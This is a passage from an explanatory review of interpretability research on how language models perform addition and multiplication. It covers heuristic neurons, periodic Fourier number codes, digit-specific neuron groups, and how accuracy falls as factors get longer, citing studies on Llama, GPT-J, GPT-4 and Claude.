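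The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually during training. At each earlier point, neurons that would remain in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution, and the rest came from neurons that later dropped out. Removing the neurons whose rules applied to each problem, 25 per layer, brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. On the study's project page, Nikankin and colleagues argue that this makes a separate algorithmic mechanism unlikely.

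Pythia-6.9B is a poor model for settling that question, because even its final version gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, since about half of the quotients are 0. The removal test also used only problems that the model solved, and the few subtractions it solved may be unusual. Because Pythia-6.9B never learned to subtract reliably, it can't show whether good subtraction starts as rules of thumb and later becomes more systematic.

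### Rules of thumb or parts of a method?

Calling a neuron a detector of "answers that end in 8" doesn't explain how it detects them. The answer isn't in the prompt, so the neuron has to respond to some combination of 226 and 68. If many neurons do this in a coordinated way, together they may be a method for computing the answer.

One possibility is that the model adds digit by digit. *Modular Arithmetic* reports separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in several models, including Llama 3 8B. In one example, the researchers gave the model 347 + 231 and replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed from 578 to 573, taking only its last digit from the second sum. Across 200 pairs of sums without carries, swapping a single group in Llama 3 8B produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens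 and 68.5% for hundreds.

On this view, a rule about remainders on division by 5 could be part of the units group, and a rule about answers from 200 to 290 could be part of the groups for higher digits. A small check supports this: a neuron that responds to even answers turned up in the units group, and one that responds to answers from 900 to 999 turned up in the hundreds group. But the researchers describe the check as exploratory, and their groups are very large. On average, about 60% of a layer's neurons belong to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

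The digit groups also leave out carrying, the hardest part of addition. When the researchers moved the units group from 347 + 415, where the units carry, into 347 + 231 = 578, the probability of 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, rose much more than that of 582, which has both. Some other part of the model must handle carries, and rules about the range of the whole answer could do so without computing a carry explicitly.

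*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case that the model uses a systematic method. The researchers found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that account for most of the layer's contribution to adding two numbers up to 100. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 95% to 24%. When the researchers instead set all the other neurons in the layer's MLP to zero, the model still got 86% right.

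The 28 neurons form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group computes where the sum falls in its cycle. A neuron in the group for 10 responds the same way to 4, 14 and 24, so Nikankin and colleagues' program could well label such a neuron as a rule about remainders or last digits. Together, the groups narrow the sum down to one number, using periodic number codes called Fourier features. The same neurons also help with questions about months, weekdays and hours, which would be surprising if each were a rule memorised for one kind of sum.

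The two descriptions may therefore fit many of the same neurons, at least for addition. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism. Their study also covers multiplication and division, where there is less evidence for a systematic method. They acknowledge that they defined the types of rule from patterns people can recognise, and that a model that writes one digit per token might work differently. The follow-up studies that examine neurons most closely use only Llama models, so they provide little evidence about the much larger systems of 2026.

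### Width in place of serial steps

Solving 226 − 68 by the school method takes two borrows, one after the other, but a correct answer from Llama 3 8B isn't evidence that it did two steps in sequence. Rules in the same layer all work at once, and each can respond to both operands directly. With enough neurons, a model can therefore solve a problem that takes many steps on paper without doing those steps.

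A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may lack a rule or the right rules may have given the correct answer too little support. Either problem could also explain why accuracy declines on longer numbers. There are about 800,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and about 800 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, so learned rules that cover the first set well may cover the second poorly, however many layers the model has.

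The rules may not all operate in parallel. They are spread over 16 layers, and indirect rules are thought to feed later ones. The circuit has at least four stages: early neurons encode each number, attention copies these encodings to the equals sign, indirect rules pick out features of the operands, and direct rules raise the scores of answers. Nikankin and colleagues call the rules independent, but their removal tests don't measure how long the chains of rules are.

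Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, come closer to measuring this. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K questions. Layers in the second half were important for the prediction, but skipping one changed the work of later layers only a little, as one would expect if the late layers mostly add separate contributions to the same answer. They also gave Llama 3.1 8B an arithmetic problem with several steps. The numbers for the later steps did not stay important into later layers, although a model that did the steps in order should have needed them for longer. They tested few examples, and the models may use their layers differently on other problems.

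The 28 neurons in layer 18 suggest that a short sum can take very few layers. For questions such as "what month is six months after August?", both inputs are still separately readable just before that layer's MLP and the result is readable just after it, so a single MLP combines 6 and 8 into 14. For plain sums the change is less clean, and the model may have started combining the numbers earlier.

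The calendar questions also require a second step, such as turning 14 into February, which the model does in later layers. Feucht and colleagues took questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", and copied its activations into an ordinary addition problem. In 63% of these tests, the model then wrote the correct sum, which for this example is 30. So it had often done the addition but failed to convert the result into a month, even though about a dozen layers were left.

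In a sum such as 111,382 + 111,634, Llama 3 needs one more rule about a range, to detect that 382 + 634 reaches 1,000, because no rule about a single three-digit token can determine whether a carry arrives from the next one. Longer numbers could require serial steps if a carry had to pass through a whole three-digit group, but that happens only when the two numbers in that group add up to exactly 999, about once in a thousand random cases. Llama 3 8B's poor accuracy on sums of numbers longer than three digits therefore looks more like the result of a missing rule than of a chain of carries too long for its layers.

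## Periodic number codes and parallel routes to a sum

The 28 neurons that do much of the adding in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B respond periodically to numbers, and researchers have found similar periodic patterns in many other models. These patterns suggest that a model could add by computing the answer's remainders and rough size separately, then selecting the number that matches both.

### How remainders and a rough size determine a number

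The sum 47 + 28 can be found from remainders and a rough estimate. Divided by 2, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 0, so the sum is odd. Divided by 5, they leave remainders of 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the sum is a multiple of 5. An odd multiple of 5 must end in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to pick the right one. An estimate of 77, or any other between 70 and 80, gives 75.

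To add 47 and 28, the school method carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The model's method has no carry step because its estimate uses both full numbers, not just their tens digits, and so already includes whatever the units add.

A network can store a remainder as a position on a circle. For a circle with period T, the number n becomes the pair

cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T).

With a period of 10, the circle is like a clock face with ten hours, 36° apart. 47 is at the same position as 7, at 252°, and 28 is at the same position as 8, at 288°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On a circle with a period of 100, 47 is at 169.2° and 28 is at 100.8°, which add up to 270°, the position of 75.

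Such pairs are called Fourier features. Short periods, or high frequencies, separate neighbouring numbers clearly but carry no information about size. Long periods, or low frequencies, carry information about size but place neighbouring numbers close together. With a period of 100, neighbours are only 3.6° apart, so a slight error in the angle changes the number.

To choose an answer, a model could score every candidate x by adding up one wave per period, cos(2π(x − 75)/T), which peaks at the right answer:

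| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 74 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 77 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 80 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

After 75, the strongest candidates are 65 and 85, which are tied. Only the longest wave distinguishes them from 75, so a model that works like this should often be wrong by exactly 10. Adding a wave with a period of 20 would make such mistakes less likely, because if it peaks at 75, it has troughs at 65 and 85.

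### Waves in a fine-tuned GPT-2

The first detailed evidence that language models add this way came from Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260 and one-token answers. The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of the held-out questions right.

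The researchers converted the output of each attention and MLP block into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. Other blocks raised the scores of all numbers ending in 8, or of all numbers close to 108. The five strongest periodic components of the final scores were enough to identify 108 as the answer.

They then filtered out either the long waves or the short ones, with the dividing line at a period of about 10:

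| Filtered blocks | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model's errors fit the theory. Without long-period components in the MLPs, it still got the last digit right but missed the sum by 10, 50 or 100. Removing short-period components from attention led to errors of less than 6.

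When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on addition from random starting weights, it reached only 53.95% accuracy. They then gave it the number vectors from a pre-trained model, kept those fixed, and trained everything else from scratch. Accuracy rose to 100% in all five runs. The model had 12 layers both times, so the low accuracy came from a poor representation of numbers rather than too little depth.

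For some larger models, Zhou and colleagues could examine only the mistakes. All the wrong sums from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those from Google's PaLM-2. Such errors are expected if the models use periodic number codes, but a model that simply gets the tens digit wrong would also make them.

### The helix and the clock

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied models without fine-tuning them, using every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

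They describe the vector for a number a with nine quantities: a itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, the points for different numbers would lie on a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs steadily. The researchers also call the version with four circles a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this code, they ran it on one sum, replaced the vector at the first number with the vector their formula gives for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer for each method, the rises were:

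| Replacement vector | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector for the new number | 8.34 |
| Helix, nine quantities | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a, nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix therefore has about 86% of the real vector's effect. It also works for numbers that the researchers left out of the fit, and it stops working if they shuffle the numbers before fitting.

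In what they call the Clock method, a model adds by rotation, as in the example with 47 and 28. Nanda and colleagues had described the method in 2023 in a one-layer transformer trained on sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Kantamneni and Tegmark divide the work as follows:

1. The early layers represent a and b as helices, each at its own position.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
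3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, are enough to solve 80% of the problems in the test when every other neuron is held at its average value. Kantamneni and Tegmark then replaced the inputs to these neurons with a formula made of waves in a, b and a + b. With the formula, accuracy was about three quarters of what it was with the real inputs, so the formula covers most but not all of what the neurons do.

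A bigger gap is that nobody has observed the rotation itself. The network would have to multiply waves, for example through the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and the researchers could not find this calculation in GPT-J. The helix for a + b also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and the researchers think Llama probably uses a modified method. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than nine general-purpose directions (5.16 against 6.65), so the code may have further parts that matter outside addition.

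Of the wrong numbers GPT-J gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Missed carries do not seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for these to come from sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more. A poor estimate of the sum's size can cause an error of 10 whether or not the units carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors to the last stage, where GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10 and slope slightly in favour of smaller numbers.

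Qwen3-4B's mistakes instead cluster where a carry is borderline. Qwen outputs one digit at a time and GPT-J outputs the whole answer at once, so the two models may well fail for different reasons.

### Two routes to 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar division of labour in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built a stand-in for the model that replaces its MLP neurons with 30 million "features", each meant to respond to one recognisable thing. They then traced how these features influenced one another in producing the answer.

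For 36 + 59, the trace shows two parallel routes. On the approximate route, features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which feeds into one for a sum near 92. On the exact route, a feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a 6 to a 9, and then to one for sums that end in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in an addition table, and Claude also uses it outside ordinary sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude wrote 1998. This shows that the feature helps determine the last digit, and its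 range of uses makes it unlikely that Claude has merely memorised 36 + 59.

When asked how it got 95, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how it produced the answer in that conversation and found the same two routes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding. A model's account of its steps is therefore poor evidence of how many steps it took.

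Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from these successes. The trace describes the stand-in, which reproduces Claude imperfectly, so interventions on Claude itself, like the swap that produced 1998, are better evidence than the trace.

### Separate neurons for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic*, the study that changed Llama 3 8B's answer from 578 to 573 by swapping the units neurons, instead splits addition by decimal place. It looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digit pair in one column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column, so a units neuron should respond similarly to all three.

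Each group is fairly specific to one digit. Swapping the hundreds group in Llama 3 8B was meant to change only the hundreds digit of the answer. The swap raised the average probability of that intended answer from 0.23% to 45.79% and had much less effect on answers with other digits changed. In OLMo 2 7B, swaps produced exactly the intended sum 44% to 54% of the time, depending on the digit. In Llama 3 70B, the rate was only 15% to 33.5%, so the evidence is weaker for the largest model tested.

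Decimal digits fit easily into the periodic account. The units digit is the remainder on division by 10, and a circle with a period of 100 adds the information needed for the tens digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe ordinary decimal notation as a kind of helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. However, a separate tens group differs from an estimate of the whole sum, because only the estimate automatically includes any carry from the units.

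Models that write one digit at a time have less to compute in each pass. When Gemma 2 9B was about to write the hundreds digit, the researchers found a large hundreds group, a tens group that was prominent only in layers 28 to 31, and no units group. This fits the idea that such models look only one column ahead.

### Does a cleaner code mean fewer mistakes?

These codes are widespread, and if models depend on them, a distorted code should cause mistakes. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all eight shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), found an exception in OLMo 2 32B.

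Štefánik and colleagues then trained a probe, which assumes that numbers are encoded in a wave pattern, to read the correct result of a calculation from each layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe succeeded far more often when the model answered correctly. That alone proves little, because the model may also encode a wrong answer in a regular wave pattern.

They also moved a model's activations, when it was about to get a product or quotient wrong, towards a vector that their probe decoded as the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of wrong products and up to 42% of wrong quotients. Because the researchers supplied the right answer, the experiment shows that later layers can use a result in this form, but not that a distorted code caused the mistakes.

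Two other results avoid this problem. The earlier study improved accuracy on arithmetic by adjusting imprecise number vectors to fit the model's own wave pattern, which contains no information about the answer to any particular problem. Štefánik and colleagues skipped the layers that moved the result away from the pattern, and accuracy on multiplication and division rose in four of six cases. If the model had been short of serial steps, removing layers should not have improved its accuracy.

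### A loose set of rules or a method?

The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe as a bag of heuristics could also be responding to periodic signals. Suppose a neuron receives a wave with a period of 100 that peaks at a sum of 75, and fires when the wave is above 0.8. It will fire for sums from 65 to 85, so it looks like a rule about a range. It will also fire from 165 to 185, which a true range rule would not do, so testing neurons over a wider span of numbers could help distinguish the two explanations.

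The argument for a general method is that a short formula explains a lot. A helix with nine terms can replace GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional vector for a number with little loss, even for numbers left out of the fit. If a model had learned each rule separately, there would be no obvious reason for so many neurons to share a few periods, or for eight models to share the same frequencies.

The case for the heuristics account rests on the combining step. A rotation would handle every pair of numbers in the same way, but nobody has isolated one in these models. Lindsey and colleagues instead found an entry in a table at this step in Claude. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that addition and subtraction shared on average only 9% to 20% of the 100 most important neurons for each digit in a layer. This also fits tables better, because subtraction is the same rotation in reverse and might be expected to use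 the same neurons. The small transformers that Lee and colleagues trained also behaved more like tables, since they did badly on sums with a units digit that was missing from training.

For short sums, the two accounts are mostly compatible. A model that splits a sum into a last digit and a rough size, looks up the digit, and combines the results is following a method, even if it uses memorised rules for each part. There are only 100 possible pairs of last digits, and people memorise their sums too. "Bag of heuristics" describes the parts better than their arrangement. Llama's addition is less settled than GPT-J's because the Clock account fits it less well. Nobody has shown a comparable arrangement for multiplication or division in a large model, so the heuristics account is still better supported there.

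### What both accounts imply about serial steps

A model that adds by rotation can handle all the periods in parallel, just as rules of thumb in the same layer operate in parallel. On either account, a sum that needs more carries on paper doesn't necessarily need more serial steps in the model.

Such a model needs precision instead, and periodic codes reduce how much it needs. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a linear code by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and adding positions along it. The line fit closely (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100 this method got fewer than 20% right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. On a circle with a period of 100, an error of just under 18° is harmless once the last digit is known, because the remaining candidates are 36° apart. The same tolerance applies to a circle with a period of 1,000 once the last two digits are known. Longer numbers therefore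 require more circles, and so more width.

Determining the digits one after another would still take a serial step for each. A model can avoid this only when the whole answer is a single token, because it then scores all the candidate answers at once, as in the table for 75. Nearly all the evidence for periodic codes in addition comes from short numbers, and GPT-J appears to represent three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones.

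The layer ranges in GPT-J also do not show how many steps the addition takes. Five MLPs build the helix for the sum, but each may add its own part instead of building on the others' output. Zhou and colleagues thought that GPT-2-XL refined its answer gradually, because its early predictions were often close but wrong. Štefánik and colleagues dispute this, arguing that their probe reads results more accurately than Zhou and colleagues' method, and that its readings fit the two numbers being combined in one or a few late layers.

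Problems in which one result feeds the next are a better test of serial depth. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered one, (4 + 5) × 3, with 27 in a single forward pass. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but features that detected a further step in the expression also let later features use the 9 as an input to the multiplication.

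## Multiplying without written steps: how accuracy falls with the number of digits

Claude 3.5 Haiku needed two small operations for (4 + 5) × 3. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 one-digit multiplications, and the model must then add the results in seven columns and carry between them.

In 2023, multiplying large numbers became a standard example of what language models get wrong. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and other models of that year on multiplying numbers of up to five digits. GPT-4 got 59% of the products of two three-digit numbers right, and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell almost to zero as the numbers got longer.

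*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) gives a full grid for GPT-4, with 100 problems for each combination of lengths. The values are percentages of correct answers:

| Digits in second factor | 1 digit in first | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| 2 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 82 | 58 |
| 3 | 100 | 95 | 60 | 29 | 13 |
| 4 | 99 | 74 | 25 | 6 | 0 |
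| 5 | 100 | 59 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The prompt, "What's the answer of a\*b?", allowed GPT-4 to write out its steps. But the 6% accuracy for multiplying two four-digit numbers is close to the 4% that Deng and colleagues measured when they allowed only the product as output.

### More partial products, hardly more depth

The total number of digits does not determine GPT-4's accuracy. A two-digit number times a five-digit one involves seven digits, and so does a three-digit number times a four-digit one, yet GPT-4 got 58% to 59% of the former right and only 25% to 29% of the latter. The number of partial products orders the results better:

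| Lengths of the factors | Partial products | GPT-4's accuracy, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 8 | 74%, 82% |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 60% |
| 2 and 5 | 10 | 59%, 58% |
| 3 and 4 | 12 | 25%, 29% |
| 3 and 5 | 15 | 17%, 13% |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 6% |

A network can compute all the partial products in the same round, so this count measures width. A shallow method needs hardly any more depth for four-digit factors than for three-digit ones, because adding a column of three or four partial products in pairs takes two rounds either way. Yet GPT-4's accuracy fell from 60% to 6%. A shortage of layers could explain this drop if GPT-4 worked through the columns one by one, but not if it used the shallow method.

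Independent mistakes don't explain the drop in accuracy well either. If GPT-4 had the same chance of getting each partial product wrong, 60% accuracy on three-digit problems, which have nine partial products, would imply about 40% on four-digit problems, which have 16. Something must also get worse as there are more digits to add in each column. Qwen3-4B showed a similar effect when it added more numbers at once, and Wen and colleagues had to assume more noise for each extra number. Practice may matter too, because there are a hundred times as many pairs of four-digit numbers as of three-digit ones, and training text covers a much smaller share of them.

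*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* applies a related measure to newer models. Its "arithmetic load" is the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits. For two numbers of equal length without zeros, the load is 36 at three digits each, 64 at four and 100 at five. On typed problems, fitted accuracy falls to 50% at a load of 53 for GPT-4o, 69 for GPT-5.4 and 70 for Grok 4.20, though these are not strictly scores for direct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, but it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models.

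### What the computation graphs measure

Dziri and colleagues wanted a more exact measure of difficulty than the number of digits, so they drew each calculation as a graph. Every value in the calculation is a node, and arrows lead to it from the values it depends on. The permitted operations are one-digit multiplication, addition, taking the last digit, carrying and joining digits together. With these operations, 7 × 49 takes five steps in sequence:

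1. Multiply 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28.
2. Split 63 into the digit 3 and the carry 6.
3. Add 28 + 6 = 34.
4. Split 34 into the digit 4 and the carry 3.
5. Join the digits to get 343.

The graph's depth is the length of its longest path, which is 5 here. Its average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, which is 11 ÷ 5 = 2.2 if the three input digits count as nodes. Dziri and colleagues found that accuracy fell as average parallelism rose, though larger problems also have deeper graphs.

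The graph describes the school method. A model that computes the column sums in parallel and uses carry lookahead follows a much shallower graph, so multiplication can be done with less depth than the school method needs. Dziri and colleagues note that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express in principle, but they are concerned with whether models learn to solve them.

### Matching fragments seen in training

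Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, up to four digits by two, with answers but no written steps. It became nearly perfect on held-out problems of the same sizes, so it had enough layers to compute those products. Its accuracy dropped sharply on larger problems. Training for 420,000 steps, far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, cost about $50,000 and did not help.

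The researchers then trained GPT-3 to write out every step, on problems of up to three digits by two digits. It was again nearly perfect on those sizes and failed on larger ones. Writing out the steps lets a model use as many passes as it needs, so the limited depth of one pass cannot be the only reason GPT-3 failed to extend the method to longer numbers.

GPT-4 did better at most problem sizes when the prompt contained worked examples, but its accuracy still fell to zero on the hardest problems. *Seq-VCR* (2024) reports that in Deng and colleagues' test with written working, the older GPT-3.5 scored 43% on four-digit factors and 5% on five-digit ones.

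Dziri and colleagues propose that models solve such problems by matching fragments of computation graphs seen in training. For each value in a model's written working, the researchers took the fragment of the graph that leads up to it and counted how often that fragment appeared in the training data. These fragments were significantly more common when the final answer was right than when it was wrong.

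This is a correlation, and fragments that are common in training may also be easier. The comparison also requires a graph written by the model, so it is weak evidence of how a model arrives at a direct answer. Another finding is more relevant to that question. On four-by-two-digit problems, a size the model had not seen in its training with written steps, 82.3% of correct final answers came after steps containing at least one error. Dziri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of memorization, but it is also consistent with the model computing part of the answer separately from the steps it writes.

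Their theoretical argument resembles the one about close carries in addition: if each step can go wrong independently, the chance of a fully correct answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. How fast it shrinks depends on the error rate. With 16 partial products, an error rate of 5% per step leaves 44% of answers right, and an error rate of 0.04% leaves more than 99%. The argument therefore doesn't imply a fixed length at which models must fail, and it applies to written steps as much as hidden ones.

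Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on 90 million products of numbers with up to four digits each, using one token per digit. The model still failed on three-digit factors. A two-layer model later learned to multiply four-digit numbers once researchers changed its training, so GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, did not fail because it had too few.

### Wrong digits with the right parity

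The positions of the wrong digits give more information than the overall score. In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues published results for five small open models on 16,991 products. They used every pair of factors with up to two digits each, and random samples of larger pairs up to three digits by four. The prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign. The models could write at most ten tokens, and the longest answers have seven digits, so there was almost no room to write out intermediate steps.

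| Model | Products right | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Accuracy falls steeply as the factors get longer, but the overall scores don't show this because nearly half of these problems have two two-digit factors. Gemma got 40% right for two digits by two, 18% for two by three, 11.6% for two by four, 2.6% for three by three and 0.8% for three by four. Its overall score implies that it solved nearly all the problems with a one-digit factor. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% right across all problems with factors of up to two digits, and 26.5% for three by three.

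Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. Of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the right parity, meaning they were even when the correct digit was even and odd when it was odd. Random wrong digits would have the right parity only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits do. For 47 × 36 = 1692, a mistake such as 1672 is therefore much more likely than 1682.

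A missed carry of 1 would make the tens digit one too low and change its parity, so missed carries of this kind can explain very few of these mistakes. Consistent with this, the study also found that the noisy quantization model, which predicts many errors of exactly one near carry boundaries, fitted the products of two-digit numbers worse than a flat line.

A model could find whether the tens digit of 47 × 36 is odd or even without working out any carry. 47 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and 36 leaves 0, so their product leaves 3 × 0 = 0. The product also ends in 2, because 7 × 6 = 42. The two-digit multiples of 4 that end in 2 are 12, 32, 52, 72 and 92, all with an odd tens digit. The model could compute the remainder and the last digit in parallel. It would then need a rough estimate of the product's size to choose 92, and an estimate that was off by about 20 would give 1672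 or 1712 instead of 1692.

Bolton and colleagues examined the models' answers but not their activations, so this route is only a possibility. They suggest more generally that periodic number codes preserve parity better than they preserve the exact digit.

The units column is less informative, because 89.8% of the errors there had the right parity against a baseline of 79.1%. The baseline is high because three quarters of products are even and the model tended to write even digits. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, the parity pattern disappeared, and 64% and 85% of the errors were off by exactly one. These mistakes look more like wrong carries, although only the largest problems have these columns.

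Llama and Gemma show no parity effect. Bolton and colleagues suspect these models may be too inaccurate for a pattern to emerge. Putting spaces between the digits, so that Llama processed them one at a time, made no difference. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the effect, since Qwen3.5-0.8B solved more problems than the larger Qwen model and had a much weaker parity effect. The parity effect shows one way a direct answer can be partly right, but there is no evidence that models in general multiply like this.

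### The first digit right and the last digit wrong

The last digit of a product is the easiest to compute, because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. In 592 × 392 = 232,064, it comes from 2 × 2 = 4. The first digit can depend on every digit of both factors. For example, adding 1 to 31622776601683793319 changes the first digit of its square from 9 to 1.

Yet some models do better on the first digit. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral two solved examples and then a multiplication problem to complete. They ran each problem repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and measured the probability the model gave to the correct digit. The table shows averages over ten problems. For its last column, the researchers gave the model all the correct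 earlier digits.

| Model and lengths of the factors | First digit | Last digit | Last digit after correct earlier digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 2 and 2 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 7B, 5 and 5 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B, 2 and 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B, 5 and 5 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, 2 and 2 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, 5 and 5 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

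Counting steps would lead us to expect the opposite. If a model multiplied exactly but ran out of layers, it should still get the last digit right, since that takes one lookup however long the factors are, but it should get the first digit wrong, since that needs every carry.

The first digit is easier to get because an estimate usually suffices. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models round 592 × 392 to 600 × 400 = 240,000, which gives the correct first digit, 2. This shortcut takes few sequential steps and fails only when the product is close to a value where the first digit changes, as with the two squares.

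The poor results for the last digit need another explanation. For 592 × 392, both Llama 2 models' most common output in the sixth place was the marker that ends the answer, so they often stopped one digit early. A product of two three-digit numbers can have five or six digits, and a model writing from left to right has to identify which place it has reached before it can use the rule for the last digit. It may be able to calculate 2 × 2 and still not apply the result there. Correct earlier digits raised the models' confidence, although they do not shorten the calculation of the last digit. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that earlier mistakes put the model into a state where it tends to make more.

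GPT-4 did not have the same trouble with last digits. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) cites Dziri and colleagues' finding that when GPT-4 multiplied four-digit numbers, its first and last two digits were almost always right, even though the whole answer was almost always wrong. In an example from the same paper, GPT-4 wrote 58169844 instead of 58186644, getting only the middle three digits wrong. *Characterizing arithmetic length generalization performance in large language models* also reports lower accuracy for middle digits than for those at either end.

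Dziri and colleagues had predicted this pattern from the products themselves, by calculating how much of the uncertainty about one digit of the answer disappears when two digits of the factors are known. If Y is a digit of the answer, X the known digits and H the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, this share is

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

For two four-digit factors, the results are:

| Digit of the answer | Known digits | Uncertainty removed |
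|---|---|---|
| First | First digit of each factor | 79% |
| Second | First digit of each factor | 9% |
| Second to last | Last digit of each factor | 10% |
| Last | Last digit of each factor | 100% |

A model can learn simple rules for the digits at both ends of the answer, but the middle digits require many partial products at once. (The calculation counts every answer as eight digits, with a leading zero if necessary.)

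Mistakes in the middle digits are weaker evidence against a limit on depth than mistakes in the last digits. A model that worked from the right until it ran out of steps, and estimated the leading digits separately, would get both ends right and the middle wrong. But so would a model that added the middle columns with too little precision, because those columns contain the most partial products.

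### Direct answers from newer models

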